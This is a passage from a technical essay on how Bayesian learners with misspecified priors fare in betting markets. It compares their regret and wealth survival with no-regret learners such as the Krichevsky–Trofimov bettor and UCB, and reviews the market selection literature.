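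The Bayesian's indecision does reduce its regret somewhat. After 1,000 rounds its expected regret is about 16, compared with about 21 for a trader who always bets 0.6. The saving comes from rounds in which the Bayesian is undecided and bets close to 0.5. These rounds become increasingly rare, so the saving grows only with the square root of time. After a million rounds the saving is about 160, while the total regret is more than 20,000.

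Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023), in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, prove a related result that also holds when the states are not independent draws. The average relative entropy of the Bayesian's predictions from the truth approaches that of the model that has fitted the data best so far, even if which model fits best keeps changing.

### Regret against what?

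The upper bound also implies that the Bayesian's regret exceeds that of its best model, $T \, I_{\hat q}(\hat\theta)$, by at most $\ln(1/\hat\lambda_0)$. If all models have equal prior weight, this limit is about 1.1 for three models and 13.8 for a million. It does not grow with time, and it holds even if an adversary sees each bet before choosing the state. Ryabko (2020) points out in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* that the limit depends only on the prior weight, not on what generates the data.

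A Bayesian with a finite prior is therefore an excellent no-regret learner if it is compared only with betting one of its own models throughout. In the market, its regret grows linearly with time because it is compared with every fixed division of wealth, and the best one may not be among its models.

A third comparison, with fixed mixtures of the models, falls between these two. Massari (2025) points out in *Under-reaction* that a combination of models may be more accurate than any one of them when the prior is misspecified. The four-to-one mixture of 0.8 and 0.3 in the running example is such a combination, so the Bayesian has linear regret even against mixtures of its own models. If state 1 had probability 0.95 instead, no mixture could do better in the long run than the model 0.9. The Bayesian would then match the best mixture in the long run but still lose 0.017 per round to a bet of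 0.95.

Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019), in *Soft-Bayes*, see no reason to expect a Bayesian learner to compete with fixed mixtures of its models, since those mixtures are outside its model class. They design a learning rule for that harder task. In their analysis, ordinary Bayesian updating still has the best guarantee when the goal is only to match the best single model.

A trader could keep the mixture by never updating its weights. If the Bayesian in the running example ignored all data and repeated its opening bet of two thirds, it would lose only 0.0025 per round relative to the truth, about an eleventh of what it loses after learning. The loss is this small only because the average of the three models happens to be close to 0.7. If state 1 had probability 0.3, the trader that never learned would lose 0.28 per round, while the Bayesian would become certain of the correct model. *Universal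 Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) shows that, for any fixed weights, the regret against the best mixture in hindsight is at most the number of rounds times the relative entropy between the best weights and the ones used. Unless the weights are right from the start, this bound grows in proportion to time.

Some papers on misspecified learning use "regret" only for comparison with the learner's own models. In *Sequential prediction under log-loss and misspecification*, Feder and Polyanskiy (2021) add up the relative entropies of the learner's predictions from the truth, then subtract $T$ times the smallest relative entropy in the class. By this measure, the Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 has small, bounded regret, because the subtraction removes the 28 units it loses by betting 0.8 for 1,000 rounds.

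This explains why their results sound so much more favourable. They study a learner whose models are normal distributions with a known spread and an unknown mean in $d$ dimensions. The lowest worst-case regret this learner can guarantee is asymptotically the same whether one of its models is true or the data are independent draws from any distribution. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, also find that this kind of regret depends mainly on the class of models and hardly at all on the wider set of distributions the data might come from. Both papers measure the extra loss from having to find the best model in a class, but a trader also pays for that model's own error in every round.

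Feder and Polyanskiy's results contain a counterpart to the constant $(S-1)/2$. If the learner must do well on every individual sequence, instead of on average over random data, its guaranteed regret rises by $d/2$, or half a unit for each unknown number. The betting market's constant is also half a unit per unknown number, because $S$ probabilities that add up to one leave only $S-1$ unknown.

### Infinitely many models

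In a finite list of wrong models, one is closest to the truth, and its relative entropy is positive. An infinite list may have no closest model. Suppose state 1 has probability $1/\sqrt2$, about 0.7071, and the prior gives some weight to every fraction between 0 and 1. Every model is wrong, because $1/\sqrt2$ is not a fraction. But a bet of 0.7 loses only about 0.00012 per round to the truth, a bet of 0.707 loses about 0.00000003, and other fractions lose even less.

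The Bayesian's regret is at most $T \, I_{\hat q}(\theta) + \ln(1/\lambda_0)$ for every model $\theta$ on the list, where $\lambda_0$ is that model's prior weight. If we divide this bound by $T$, the second term goes to zero as $T$ grows, and we can make the first as small as we like by choosing a suitable model. So the regret per round goes to zero. Ryabko gives this argument for priors on the fractions and shows that any positive weights work.

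The weights do affect how fast the regret grows. Suppose the prior arranges the models in levels, with the multiples of 1/2 on level 1, of 1/4 on level 2, of 1/8 on level 3 and so on, leaving out 0 and 1. Level $m$ gets a total weight of $1/(m(m+1))$, divided equally among its models. After a million rounds, at least one multiple of 1/1024 on level 10 is so close to the observed frequency that its own regret is at most about 1.2. Its small prior weight adds 11.6, so the Bayesian's regret is at most about 13. The Bayesian with three models would have a regret of about 24,500. In general, the regret with this prior is roughly $\tfrac12 \ln T$ plus a term that grows more slowly. Priors that spread their weight over all possible distributions behave similarly.

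A model's total loss can also stay bounded even if the model is wrong in every round, provided its errors shrink fast enough. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows that when the total relative entropy of some model from the truth never exceeds a constant, the Bayesian's total loss relative to the truth never exceeds that constant plus $\ln(1/\lambda_0)$. For example, if the true probability of state 1 is 0.7 and a model gives it $0.7 + 0.1/t$ in round $t$, the model is wrong in every round, but its expected losses never add up to more than about 0.04.

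Once models can change over time like this, the prior weights can determine whether regret is linear. Ryabko gives an example in which state 1 occurs in every round. Model $k$ predicts with certainty that state 1 will occur in each of the first $k$ rounds and state 2 in every later round. Every model eventually fails, but there is always one that has not failed yet. If the prior weights are proportional to $1/k^2$, the Bayesian's regret is about 7 after 1,000 rounds and grows like $\ln T$. If the weights instead halve from each model to the next, the regret is about 692 after 1,000 rounds and grows in proportion to time, because each failure removes half of the remaining capital.

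Ryabko also proves that for some infinite sets of predictors, every Bayesian mixture of the set's members has linear regret, even though another method has regret per round that goes to zero against the whole set. This cannot happen in the market of Easley and colleagues, where each model is a fixed distribution that gives every state at least some minimum probability. Any set of such models has a countable subset with members arbitrarily close to every model in the set. A Bayesian learner whose prior puts positive weight on each member of that subset has sublinear regret against the whole set.

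## How does regret decide who keeps the wealth?

Prices cancel when we compare two traders' wealth, so only their bets matter. Over $T$ rounds, the logarithm of trader $n$'s wealth relative to trader $m$'s changes by

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \alpha^n_{t,s_t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln \alpha^m_{t,s_t}$$

Both traders' regrets use the same best fixed bet as a benchmark, so it cancels when we subtract one regret from the other:

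$$\ln \frac{w^n_T}{w^m_T} = R^m_T - R^n_T + \ln \frac{w^n_0}{w^m_0}$$

Easley and colleagues base their comparison of learners on this identity, which holds exactly after any number of rounds and for any sequence of states. In the three rounds worked by hand, the Bayesian's regret was 0.491 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's was 0.863. The difference is 0.372, and $e^{0.372}$ is 1.45, the ratio of their wealth shares (59.2% to 40.8%).

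Any other common benchmark would cancel in the same way, so the identity is only bookkeeping. It is useful because a trader's regret depends on nothing but its own bets and the states. A regret guarantee proved for a learner in isolation therefore still holds in a market, whoever the other traders are. With any number of traders, the wealth shares are

$$w^n_T = \frac{w^n_0 \, e^{-R^n_T}}{\sum_m w^m_0 \, e^{-R^m_T}}$$

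### How low regret has to be

Easley and colleagues conclude that a trader survives only if its regret stays within a constant of every competitor's. If its regret exceeds one competitor's by an amount that grows without limit, the ratio of that competitor's wealth to the trader's also grows without limit. The competitor cannot own more than the whole market, so the trader's share goes to zero. Conversely, if $N$ traders start with equal wealth and one trader's regret never exceeds anyone else's by more than $c$, its share never falls below $1/(1+(N-1)e^c)$.

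So low regret does not guarantee survival. A trader whose regret grows like $\ln T$ has almost no regret per round, but its share of the wealth still goes to zero against a trader whose regret grows like $\tfrac12 \ln T$. After a million rounds, the second trader has roughly a thousand times as much wealth. In general, the worse trader's relative wealth decays polynomially, like $T^{-k}$, when the gap in regret is $k \ln T$, and exponentially, like $e^{-cT}$, when the gap is $cT$.

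The table shows both kinds of decay, assuming that both bettors start with equal wealth and that states occur in their true proportions. In the first contest, the Bayesian with models 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 bets against a Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor. In the second, the true model, 0.7, replaces the Bayesian's 0.8 model.

| Rounds | Share of the Bayesian with a wrong prior | Share of the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor against a Bayesian with the true model |
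|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 37% |
| 100 | 20% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 130 billion | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 in $5 \times 10^{120}$ | 2.3% |

The no-regret learner, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor, loses the second contest because its regret keeps growing, although slowly, while the Bayesian's regret stays within $\ln 3$ of the regret of a trader who knows the truth. In the long run, the no-regret learner's share of the wealth falls to a tenth of its earlier value each time the number of rounds grows a hundredfold.

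Easley and colleagues simulated a similar contest in which a Bayesian and a UCB learner both chose among the models 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The Bayesian drove the UCB learner out. In another simulation, a Bayesian with these three models competed against one that also had 0.5 as a fourth, and each started with equal weights on its models. Both survived. Each ends up with only the capital that it first gave to the true model, which is a third of the first Bayesian's initial wealth and a quarter of the second's, so their wealth settles at a ratio of 4 to 3.

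A Bayesian with a finite prior that leaves out the truth has linear regret, so its share of the wealth goes to zero against any no-regret learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds however small the Bayesian's error is and however slowly the other learner learns. Adding other traders doesn't change this, because they don't affect the ratio of the Bayesian's wealth to the no-regret learner's.

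The proof assumes that states are independent draws from a fixed distribution, traders can bet on each state separately, every model gives each state at least some minimum probability, and everyone reinvests the same fraction of wealth. The first assumption can be relaxed if the competitor's regret guarantee holds for every sequence of states, as the lower bound on the Bayesian's regret does. The Bayesian's share of wealth then goes to zero whenever the observed frequencies stay some fixed distance away from all its models.

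Some traders neither survive nor vanish by these definitions. Suppose state 1 has probability 0.5, and one trader always bets 0.4 on it while another always bets 0.6. The two take turns owning almost all the wealth, just as nearly all of a Bayesian's weight shifts back and forth between two tied models. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) counts both traders as survivors because its definition requires only that a trader's consumption does not converge to zero.

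### The market as a Bayesian

Since wealth shares follow Bayes' rule, with the price as the predictive distribution, the market's prices come with a guarantee too. Let $L$ be the price's log loss, the sum over all rounds of $-\ln p_{s_t}$, and let $L_i$ be the same sum for trader $i$'s bets. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that

$$L \le L_i + \ln \frac{1}{w^i_0}$$

for every trader and every sequence of states, because trader $i$'s wealth after $T$ rounds is $w^i_0 e^{L - L_i}$ and cannot exceed the total wealth, which is 1. A Bayesian has the same guarantee relative to its models.

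One no-regret learner is therefore enough to make the price a no-regret prediction. Suppose the Bayesian with the wrong prior and the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor each start with half the wealth. After 1,000 rounds in which state 1 occurs 700 times, the Bayesian's regret is 29.3 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's is 3.7. The price's regret exceeds the latter by at most $\ln 2$, so it is at most about 4.4.

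The market, whose hypotheses are its traders, avoids the Bayesian's linear regret because one trader adapts to whatever frequencies occur. If every trader bet a fixed, wrong distribution, the market would suffer linear regret too.

Evolutionary game theory has an equivalent rule, the replicator dynamics, in which a type's share of the population grows with its fitness relative to the average. In the market, a trader's fitness is their bet on the state that occurred, and the average fitness is the price. Thomas Norman shows, under a Markov assumption, that consumption shares also follow this rule in an economy where everyone has logarithmic utility.

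### The market selection hypothesis

Economists relied on arguments of this kind long before anyone proved them. Critics of the theory of the firm objected that managers lack the information to maximise profits. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that, under competition, firms that happen to act like profit maximisers prosper and expand, while others lose resources. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if such selection is the reason to believe in profit maximisation, economists should build their theories on selection itself.

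Paul Cootner applied the idea to asset prices in 1964. He argued that if some traders consistently forecast better than average, they would accumulate wealth, their forecasts would gain weight in the market, and prices would move closer to true values. Blume and Easley, whose survey tells this history, named the idea the market selection hypothesis.

A formal study published in 1992 only partly supported the idea that markets favour traders who predict accurately. According to the summary in Sandroni (2000), *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, if all traders follow the same savings rule, those who maximise the expected logarithm of next period's outcome end up with all the wealth. If no trader maximises this, the most accurate traders do not necessarily prosper, because they may bet badly even when their beliefs are good.

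For example, suppose that the true probability of state 1 is 0.7 and that a log-utility trader who believes it is 0.75 owns nearly all the wealth, so the price of a bet on state 1 is 0.75. A small rival knows the true probability but is less risk-averse, with a relative risk aversion of 0.4 compared with 1 for log utility. Because state 2 is underpriced, the rival bets 38% of its money on it, well above the true probability of 30%. If both traders save the same fraction of their wealth, the rival's log-wealth falls relative to the less accurate trader's by 0.009 per round on average.

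Sandroni let traders choose how much to save and found that if they all discount the future equally and some predict accurately, the market eliminates those who don't. Suppose both traders in the example have a discount factor of 0.95, meaning they value utility in the next round at 95% of utility now. The log-utility trader saves 95% of its wealth each round. Its rival sees a good investment and saves 97.4%. The extra saving adds 0.025 per round to the rival's log-wealth, which more than offsets the loss from its excessive bets, so it gains 0.016 per round overall.

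The 2006 paper by Blume and Easley extends this result to all economies with complete markets and bounded total consumption. Each trader buys consumption for every possible history of states until its discounted marginal utility, times the probability it gives that history, is proportional to the price. If we divide one trader's condition by another's, the price cancels again:

$$\frac{u_n'(c^n_t)}{u_m'(c^m_t)} = C \left(\frac{\beta_m}{\beta_n}\right)^t \frac{P^m(s_1, \dots, s_t)}{P^n(s_1, \dots, s_t)}$$

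Here $\beta$ is a trader's discount factor, $P$ is the probability the trader assigned to the states that occurred, and $C$ is a constant. Trader $m$'s consumption is bounded, so its marginal utility cannot go to zero. If the right-hand side grows without limit, trader $n$'s marginal utility must therefore also grow without limit, which means its consumption goes to zero. With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is $1/c$, where $c$ is consumption, and the equation becomes the identity between regret and wealth with an extra term for patience.

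The shape of the utility function affects how fast a losing trader's consumption falls, but not who loses. For traders with fixed beliefs, the survival index $\ln \beta - I_q(\text{belief})$ determines who loses, and any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. The same paper also finds that, among Bayesians whose priors contain the truth, the market selects by the size of their parameter spaces.

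De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann argued in 1991 that traders with bad beliefs could survive as a group even if each one is likely to be ruined, because a lucky few become rich fast enough to raise the group's share. Blume and Easley object in their survey that this argument takes two limits in the wrong order. For example, if a thousand of Kelly's gamblers each stake everything on separate tips that are right 70% of the time, the group's expected wealth grows by 40% per bet, but after twenty bets the expected number who still have any money is 0.8. The group's wealth can keep growing indefinitely only if the number of gamblers is infinite, because any finite group eventually goes broke.

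### When wrong beliefs can survive

Under the survival index, patience can make up for wrong beliefs. A log-utility trader saves a fraction of its wealth equal to its discount factor. Suppose a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 always bets 0.8 on state 1, and one with a discount factor of 0.95 bets the true 0.7. The first trader's error lowers its survival index by 0.0282 per round, but its extra saving raises the index by $\ln(0.98/0.95)$, or 0.0311, relative to the second trader's. The first trader ends up with all the wealth, and the price of security 1 settles at 0.8 of the two securities' total price. A misspecified Bayesian can drive out a less patient no-regret learner in the same way. Bottazzi and colleagues extend the trade-off to beliefs that never converge, using each trader's average relative entropy over time.

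Economic growth can also favour a trader with wrong beliefs. Suppose total consumption grows at rate $g$ and each trader has constant relative risk aversion $\gamma$. Blume and Easley's survey shows that the survival index then gains the term $(1-\gamma)g$. If a trader who knows the truth has $\gamma = 3$, and an equally patient trader who believes 0.8 has $\gamma = 1$, the second trader ends up with the wealth once growth exceeds about 1.4% per round.

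The informed trader expects to be richer later, and because its marginal utility falls steeply, it prefers to consume more now. Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen without any uncertainty, so fear of risk is not the reason. The informed trader does not have to become poor as its share goes to zero. At 2% growth, its consumption still rises by about 1.6% per round. If both traders have the same $\gamma$, growth makes no difference.

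Incomplete markets can protect a trader with wrong beliefs because better-informed traders may have no way to bet against those beliefs. In an example from the same survey, two traders can invest only in a single asset, which a third trader sells. The asset doubles their money every round. One trader knows this, and the other, an optimist, always expects its money to triple. Both have a relative risk aversion of ½ and are equally patient. Because the optimist expects a higher return, it saves three-eighths of its wealth each round, while the informed trader saves a quarter. Both earn the same return on their savings, so the optimist's wealth relative to the informed trader's grows by half every round.

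To profit from the optimist's mistake, the informed trader would need to sell the optimist a security that pays only if the money triples. In a more elaborate version of the example, adding such a security makes the optimist vanish. The direction of the error also matters. With log utility, saving does not depend on the expected return, so neither trader would gain on the other. With relative risk aversion above 1, a pessimist would save more than an informed trader.

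Complete markets do not guarantee that one trader ends up with all the wealth if traders follow fixed rules instead of choosing their best bets. In *Long-run Heterogeneity in an Exchange Economy with Fixed-Mix Traders*, Bottazzi, Dindo and Giachini (2016) find that traders with different wrong beliefs can coexist when each keeps fixed proportions of its wealth in long-lived assets.

In the utility functions used so far, a single number sets both how much a trader dislikes risk and how readily it postpones consumption. Recursive preferences use separate numbers for risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how strongly a trader shifts consumption to the future when expected returns rise. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, shows that with these preferences, less accurate traders can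 coexist with more accurate ones or even dominate them. This happens for broad ranges of plausible parameters when risk aversion exceeds the inverse of the elasticity.

Suppose a trader who knows that state 1 has probability 0.7 owns nearly all the wealth, so the price of security 1 is 0.7. A small trader with a risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of 1.5 believes the probability is 0.8. Its risk aversion leads it to place only 0.722 of its bets on state 1, so its error lowers its growth by just 0.12% per round. But it thinks security 1 is a bargain, so it saves 0.28% more than the large trader, and its wealth share grows by about 0.16% per round. Under ordinary expected utility, a risk aversion of 5 implies an elasticity of only 0.2. The small trader would then save less than the large one, and its share would shrink by about 0.56% per round.

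If both traders have recursive preferences with these values, the informed trader also gains whenever it holds little of the wealth, so neither can drive the other out. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) combines such preferences with borrowing limits, which make the market incomplete. Agents with wrong beliefs also survive in its simulations.

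A trader with wrong beliefs can vanish from the market even if it has market power. Leoni's *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* studies a trader that is large enough to move every price and accounts for this when planning its trades. The other traders are price-takers who predict accurately and are equally patient. In complete markets, and under conditions on the price-takers' preferences that log utility meets, the large trader vanishes unless its own predictions also become accurate.

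A manipulator already wants to give up consumption in states it considers unlikely, and it uses its influence to get better terms for doing so. If those states occur, it has sold the consumption it needed. Leoni notes that such a trader is nevertheless certain to survive according to its own beliefs.

In the betting market, prices cancel out of wealth ratios even if one trader moves them. Market power can therefore affect relative wealth only by changing how traders bet. A large trader that accounts for its effect on prices would shift its bets somewhat toward its opponents'. But as its share of wealth shrinks, its effect on prices shrinks too, and it goes back to betting according to its beliefs.

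A learner with wrong beliefs is much safer when payoffs add up instead of multiplying. Easley and colleagues give auctions and retail pricing as examples, where a slow learner can earn a profit every round without facing extinction. Suppose one seller earns 1 unit per round and another earns 0.9 because of a permanent mistake. The second seller's regret is linear, but its share of their combined earnings stays at about 47%. If the sellers instead started with equal capital and reinvested their profits, growing by 10% and 9% per round, the second seller's share of their combined capital would fall to about 29% after 100 rounds and eventually toward zero.

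## How long can a nearly correct Bayesian keep its share?

When state 1 has probability 0.7, a Bayesian that settles on 0.71 stays ahead of the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor for about 19,000 rounds but eventually loses everything to it. One that settles on 0.8 stays ahead for about 64 rounds. The Bayesian leads early because the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor starts with an estimate of 0.5 and makes its worst bets at the beginning, but the Bayesian's error lowers its expected log wealth by the same amount in every round.

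Easley and colleagues estimate how long a Bayesian survives with a prior they call $\epsilon$-inaccurate, whose closest model is at total variation distance $\epsilon$ from the truth. This distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With two states, it is the difference between their probabilities for state 1, so 0.71 is at distance 0.01 from 0.7.

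### What a small error costs

By Pinsker's inequality, the relative entropy of a model at this distance from the truth, and so the average loss of wealth per round from betting it, is at least $2\epsilon^2$. Halving the error can therefore cut the loss to a quarter.

The loss has no general upper limit, because a model can be close to the truth in total variation and still give almost no probability to a state that sometimes occurs. *Upper Bounds on the Relative Entropy and Rényi Divergence* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) proves that the loss is at most $\ln(1 + 2\epsilon^2/m)$, which is less than $2\epsilon^2/m$, where $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance and $m$ is the smallest probability in the model. Easley and colleagues use the simpler form but replace $m$ with the smallest true probability, and the resulting bound can fail. If one of two states has probability 0.1 and the model gives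 it 0.001, their formula limits the loss to 0.196 per round, but the actual loss is 0.367.

For small errors and two states, the loss is approximately

$$I_q(\theta) \approx \frac{\epsilon^2}{2q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the true probability of state 1. This equals Pinsker's minimum when the states are equally likely and rises as one of them becomes rare. Betting 0.71 when the truth is 0.7 costs 0.000241 per round. Betting 0.02 when the truth is 0.01 costs 0.0031, about 13 times as much, although both bets are off by one percentage point.

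### Setting the two regrets equal

Two traders who start with equal wealth are level when their regrets are equal, because the difference in regret is the logarithm of their wealth ratio. A Bayesian that already bets its closest model has an expected regret of at least $2\epsilon^2 T + R$ after $T$ rounds, where $R$, about $(S-1)/2$, is the expected regret of a trader who bets the truth. If the competitor's expected regret is $f(T)$, the longest possible survival time $\tau$ solves

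$$f(\tau) = 2\epsilon^2\tau + R$$

Easley and colleagues define the time a nearly correct Bayesian keeps its share as how long it holds more than half the wealth in expectation. They find that this time is at most of order $1/\epsilon^2$ against a competitor with constant regret, $1/\epsilon^3$ against one with logarithmic regret, and $1/\epsilon^4$ against one whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$.

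The first and last follow from algebra. If the competitor's regret is a constant $c$, then $\tau = (c-R)/(2\epsilon^2)$. A trader who bets the truth has $c = R$, so on average the Bayesian trails it from the first round. A competing Bayesian whose prior includes the truth has a somewhat higher $c$, because it gave some of its starting capital to wrong models. If the competitor's regret is $\sqrt{T}$, then $\tau$ is close to $1/(4\epsilon^4)$, since $R$ hardly matters over so many rounds.

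### A tighter bound for logarithmic regret

If the competitor's regret is $c \ln T$, the equation becomes $c \ln \tau = 2\epsilon^2\tau + R$, or equivalently

$$\tau = e^{R/c} \, e^{2\epsilon^2\tau/c}$$

Easley and colleagues get their bound by expanding the second exponential as a power series. The cubic term shows that the right-hand side is at least a constant times $\epsilon^6\tau^3$, so $\tau^2$ is at most of order $1/\epsilon^6$ and $\tau$ is at most of order $1/\epsilon^3$. But the fourth-power term also gives a lower bound on the exponential, and it limits $\tau$ to order $1/\epsilon^{8/3}$. Higher terms give exponents that approach 2.

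Solving the equation directly, a step that Easley and colleagues do not take, gives the exact order. The solution uses the Lambert function, the inverse of $x e^x$, for which Chatzigeorgiou (2016), in *Bounds on the Lambert function and their application to the outage analysis*, proves simple upper and lower bounds. Applied here, they show that the later of the equation's two solutions is

$$\tau = \frac{c}{2\epsilon^2}\left(1 + \sqrt{2u} + k u\right), \qquad u = \ln\frac{c}{2\epsilon^2} - \frac{R}{c} - 1$$

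for some $k$ between 2/3 and 1, as long as $u$ is positive. As the error shrinks, $u$ grows like $2\ln(1/\epsilon)$, so the survival time is of order

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

The published bound of $1/\epsilon^3$ is correct, but it suggests that a Bayesian with a small error survives longer than it does. If the Bayesian's closest model were 0.701 instead of 0.71, its error would be a tenth as large, and its survival time against the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor would rise from about 19,300 rounds to about 3 million, a factor of 156. If survival time were proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$, it would rise by a factor of 1,000.

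### Betting 0.71 when the truth is 0.7

Easley and colleagues note that $f$ must be the competitor's actual regret, whereas the guarantees for most learning algorithms are for the worst case. They call estimating the expected regret an open problem in general. The expected regret of the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule is known very precisely. *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) describes the rule as a weighted average over all possible fixed bets $\theta$ on state 1, with starting weights $1/(\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)})$. According to *Description length of canonical and microcanonical models* (2023), an average with these weights falls behind the best fixed bet in hindsight by about $\tfrac12\ln(\pi T/2)$.

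A trader who bets the truth has an expected regret of about ½, so the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's expected loss to that trader is about

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{\pi T}{2} - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12 \ln T - 0.274$$

The general formula for expected regret in Takeuchi and Barron (2024), *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures*, gives the same constant.

Suppose the two traders start with equal wealth, the states are independent draws, and the Bayesian bets 0.71 from the first round, so that it pays nothing for learning. Their expected log-wealth is level when

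$$0.000241\,\tau = \tfrac12\ln\tau - 0.274$$

which gives a $\tau$ of about 19,300. With 0.8 in place of 0.71, the loss per round is 0.0282 and $\tau$ is about 64.

The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor loses about $1/(2t)$ in log wealth in round $t$ relative to a trader who knows the truth, so it keeps falling further behind the 0.71 bettor until about round 2,070, when the 0.71 bettor typically has 21 times as much wealth. After that, the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor starts to catch up. It starts to catch up with the 0.8 bettor after only 18 rounds, and the 0.8 bettor's typical lead never exceeds a factor of two.

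The table compares three kinds of competitor, under the same assumptions.

| Competitor | Rounds until level with a 0.71 bettor | Rounds until level with a 0.8 bettor |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian that gave a third of its capital to the truth and has lost the rest | 4,600 | 39 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor | 19,300 | 64 |
| Learner with a regret of exactly $\sqrt{T}$ | 17 million | 1,200 |

These times are shorter if the Bayesian also has to learn which of its models is best. If it starts with equal weights on 0.71, 0.9 and 0.3, its regret is higher by $\ln 3$, and the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor catches up after about 14,100 rounds instead of 19,300. In the running example, where the Bayesian's models are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, the bettor catches up after about 20 rounds instead of 64. If the opponent is another Bayesian with three equally weighted models, one of which is the truth, the $\ln 3$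 cancels and the Bayesian with the wrong prior has no lasting head start.

Extra starting capital prolongs the lead only modestly. If the 0.71 bettor starts with ten times the wealth of the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor, it stays ahead for about 29,800 rounds, 10,400 more than if they started with equal wealth.

Luck matters a good deal around the crossing point. After 19,300 rounds, the logarithm of the wealth ratio has a standard deviation of about 3, so one standard deviation changes the ratio by a factor of about 20. After 40,000 rounds, the 0.71 bettor's typical share is 1%, but it still has a 14% chance of being ahead. After 100,000 rounds, that chance is about 0.03%.

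How much this matters depends on how often the traders bet. 19,300 rounds take about 77 years at one bet per trading day, but less than five and a half hours at one bet per second. Easley and colleagues are mainly interested in the long run, which they note arrives quickly in high-frequency trading. But they accept that a nearly correct Bayesian can hold a large share for some time.

They also turn the question round and ask how accurate a prior must be to keep its share for $T$ rounds. Solving the equation for $\epsilon$ gives

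$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{f(T) - R}{2T}}$$

(Their version leaves out the 2.) A Bayesian can hold half the wealth against the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor for a million rounds only if its closest model is within about 0.0018 of the truth, even when the states are equally likely and an error of a given size does the least damage.

### A million rounds against a bandit algorithm

Easley and colleagues simulated a million rounds between the running example's Bayesian and a UCB learner that could bet 0.7, 0.9 or 0.3 on state 1. The Bayesian held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds. It then lost nearly all of its share as the UCB learner came to bet 0.7 in almost every round.

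The Bayesian lasted far longer here than the roughly 20 rounds expected against the Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor, because UCB learns slowly in this market. UCB is a bandit algorithm, designed for a learner that sees only the payoff of the option it chose, so it keeps returning to options that have done badly in case they were unlucky. Each time it bets 0.3, it loses as much on average as the Bayesian loses in 12 rounds of betting 0.8. These trials are unnecessary in this market, where every bettor sees which state occurred and can work out what any other bet would have earned.

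The guarantee that Easley and colleagues quote for UCB reflects this cost. Its regret relative to the truth is at most of order

$$\ln T \sum_{k:\,\theta^k \ne q} \frac{1}{I_q(\theta^k)}$$

For the wrong options 0.9 and 0.3, the sum is about 9.5, while the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule's multiplier on $\ln T$ is ½. The guarantee also contains an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1 and UCB's regret were as high as the guarantee allows, the UCB learner would catch up with a 0.8 bettor after about 2,600 rounds. By round 5,000 the Bayesian's regret is about 142, so a UCB learner that caught up only then would have about the same regret. The Krichevsky–Trofimov bettor's regret would be about 4.5.

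The UCB learner had the correct model, 0.7, on its list, so this did not test learning without one. If it had to choose among 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, it would settle on 0.8 like the Bayesian and suffer the same linear loss. It would also keep losing wealth on trials of 0.9 and 0.3, so the Bayesian would drive it out of the market.

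## Which small random errors in updating stop a Bayesian from learning?

A Bayesian whose prior contains the truth can still fail to learn it if it makes random errors in how much weight it gives its old beliefs. Similar errors in weighing new evidence do no lasting harm. Easley and colleagues prove that errors in weighing old beliefs lead to linear regret however small they are, even if they average zero. But for a given pair of models, the loss per round shrinks so fast as the errors get smaller that it can take longer than the age of the universe to matter.

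### The noisy learner

Suppose state 1 has probability 0.7 and the learner has two models, a true one that gives state 1 probability 0.7 and a wrong one that gives it 0.8. Let $x_t$ be the log-odds of the true model over the wrong one after round $t$. Bayes' rule adds each round's evidence, $L_t$, to the log-odds, so $x_t = x_{t-1} + L_t$. The evidence is −0.134 when state 1 occurs and 0.405 when state 2 occurs. Its average, $m$, is 0.0282, which is the relative entropy of the wrong model.

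The noisy learner of Easley and colleagues instead follows

$$x_t = (1-\eta_t)\,x_{t-1} + (1+\eta_t)\,L_t$$

where $\eta_t$ is $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ with equal chance, independently each round. The learner gives slightly too much weight either to the new observation or to its old beliefs, and on average it weighs both correctly.

Suppose $\eta = 0.1$, the log-odds are 10, and state 1 occurs. Bayes' rule lowers the log-odds to 9.87. The noisy learner ends up at either 8.85 or 10.88. Its error is about 1, which is as much as the average evidence from 36 rounds. Nearly all of the error comes from giving the old log-odds the wrong weight, so at log-odds of 100 it would be about 10.

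### Why old evidence fades

Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$x_T = x_0 \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\eta_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (1+\eta_t)\,L_t \prod_{r=t+1}^{T}(1-\eta_r)$$

(Easley and colleagues print a single factor of $1+\eta_t$ in front of the whole sum, but each round's evidence should carry its own. The slip doesn't affect the conclusion.) Every later round multiplies a piece of evidence by either 0.9 or 1.1. These two factors don't cancel, because $0.9 \times 1.1 = 0.99$. The logarithm of the product is a sum of independent terms with mean

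$$\tfrac12\ln(1-\eta) + \tfrac12\ln(1+\eta) = \tfrac12 \ln(1-\eta^2)$$

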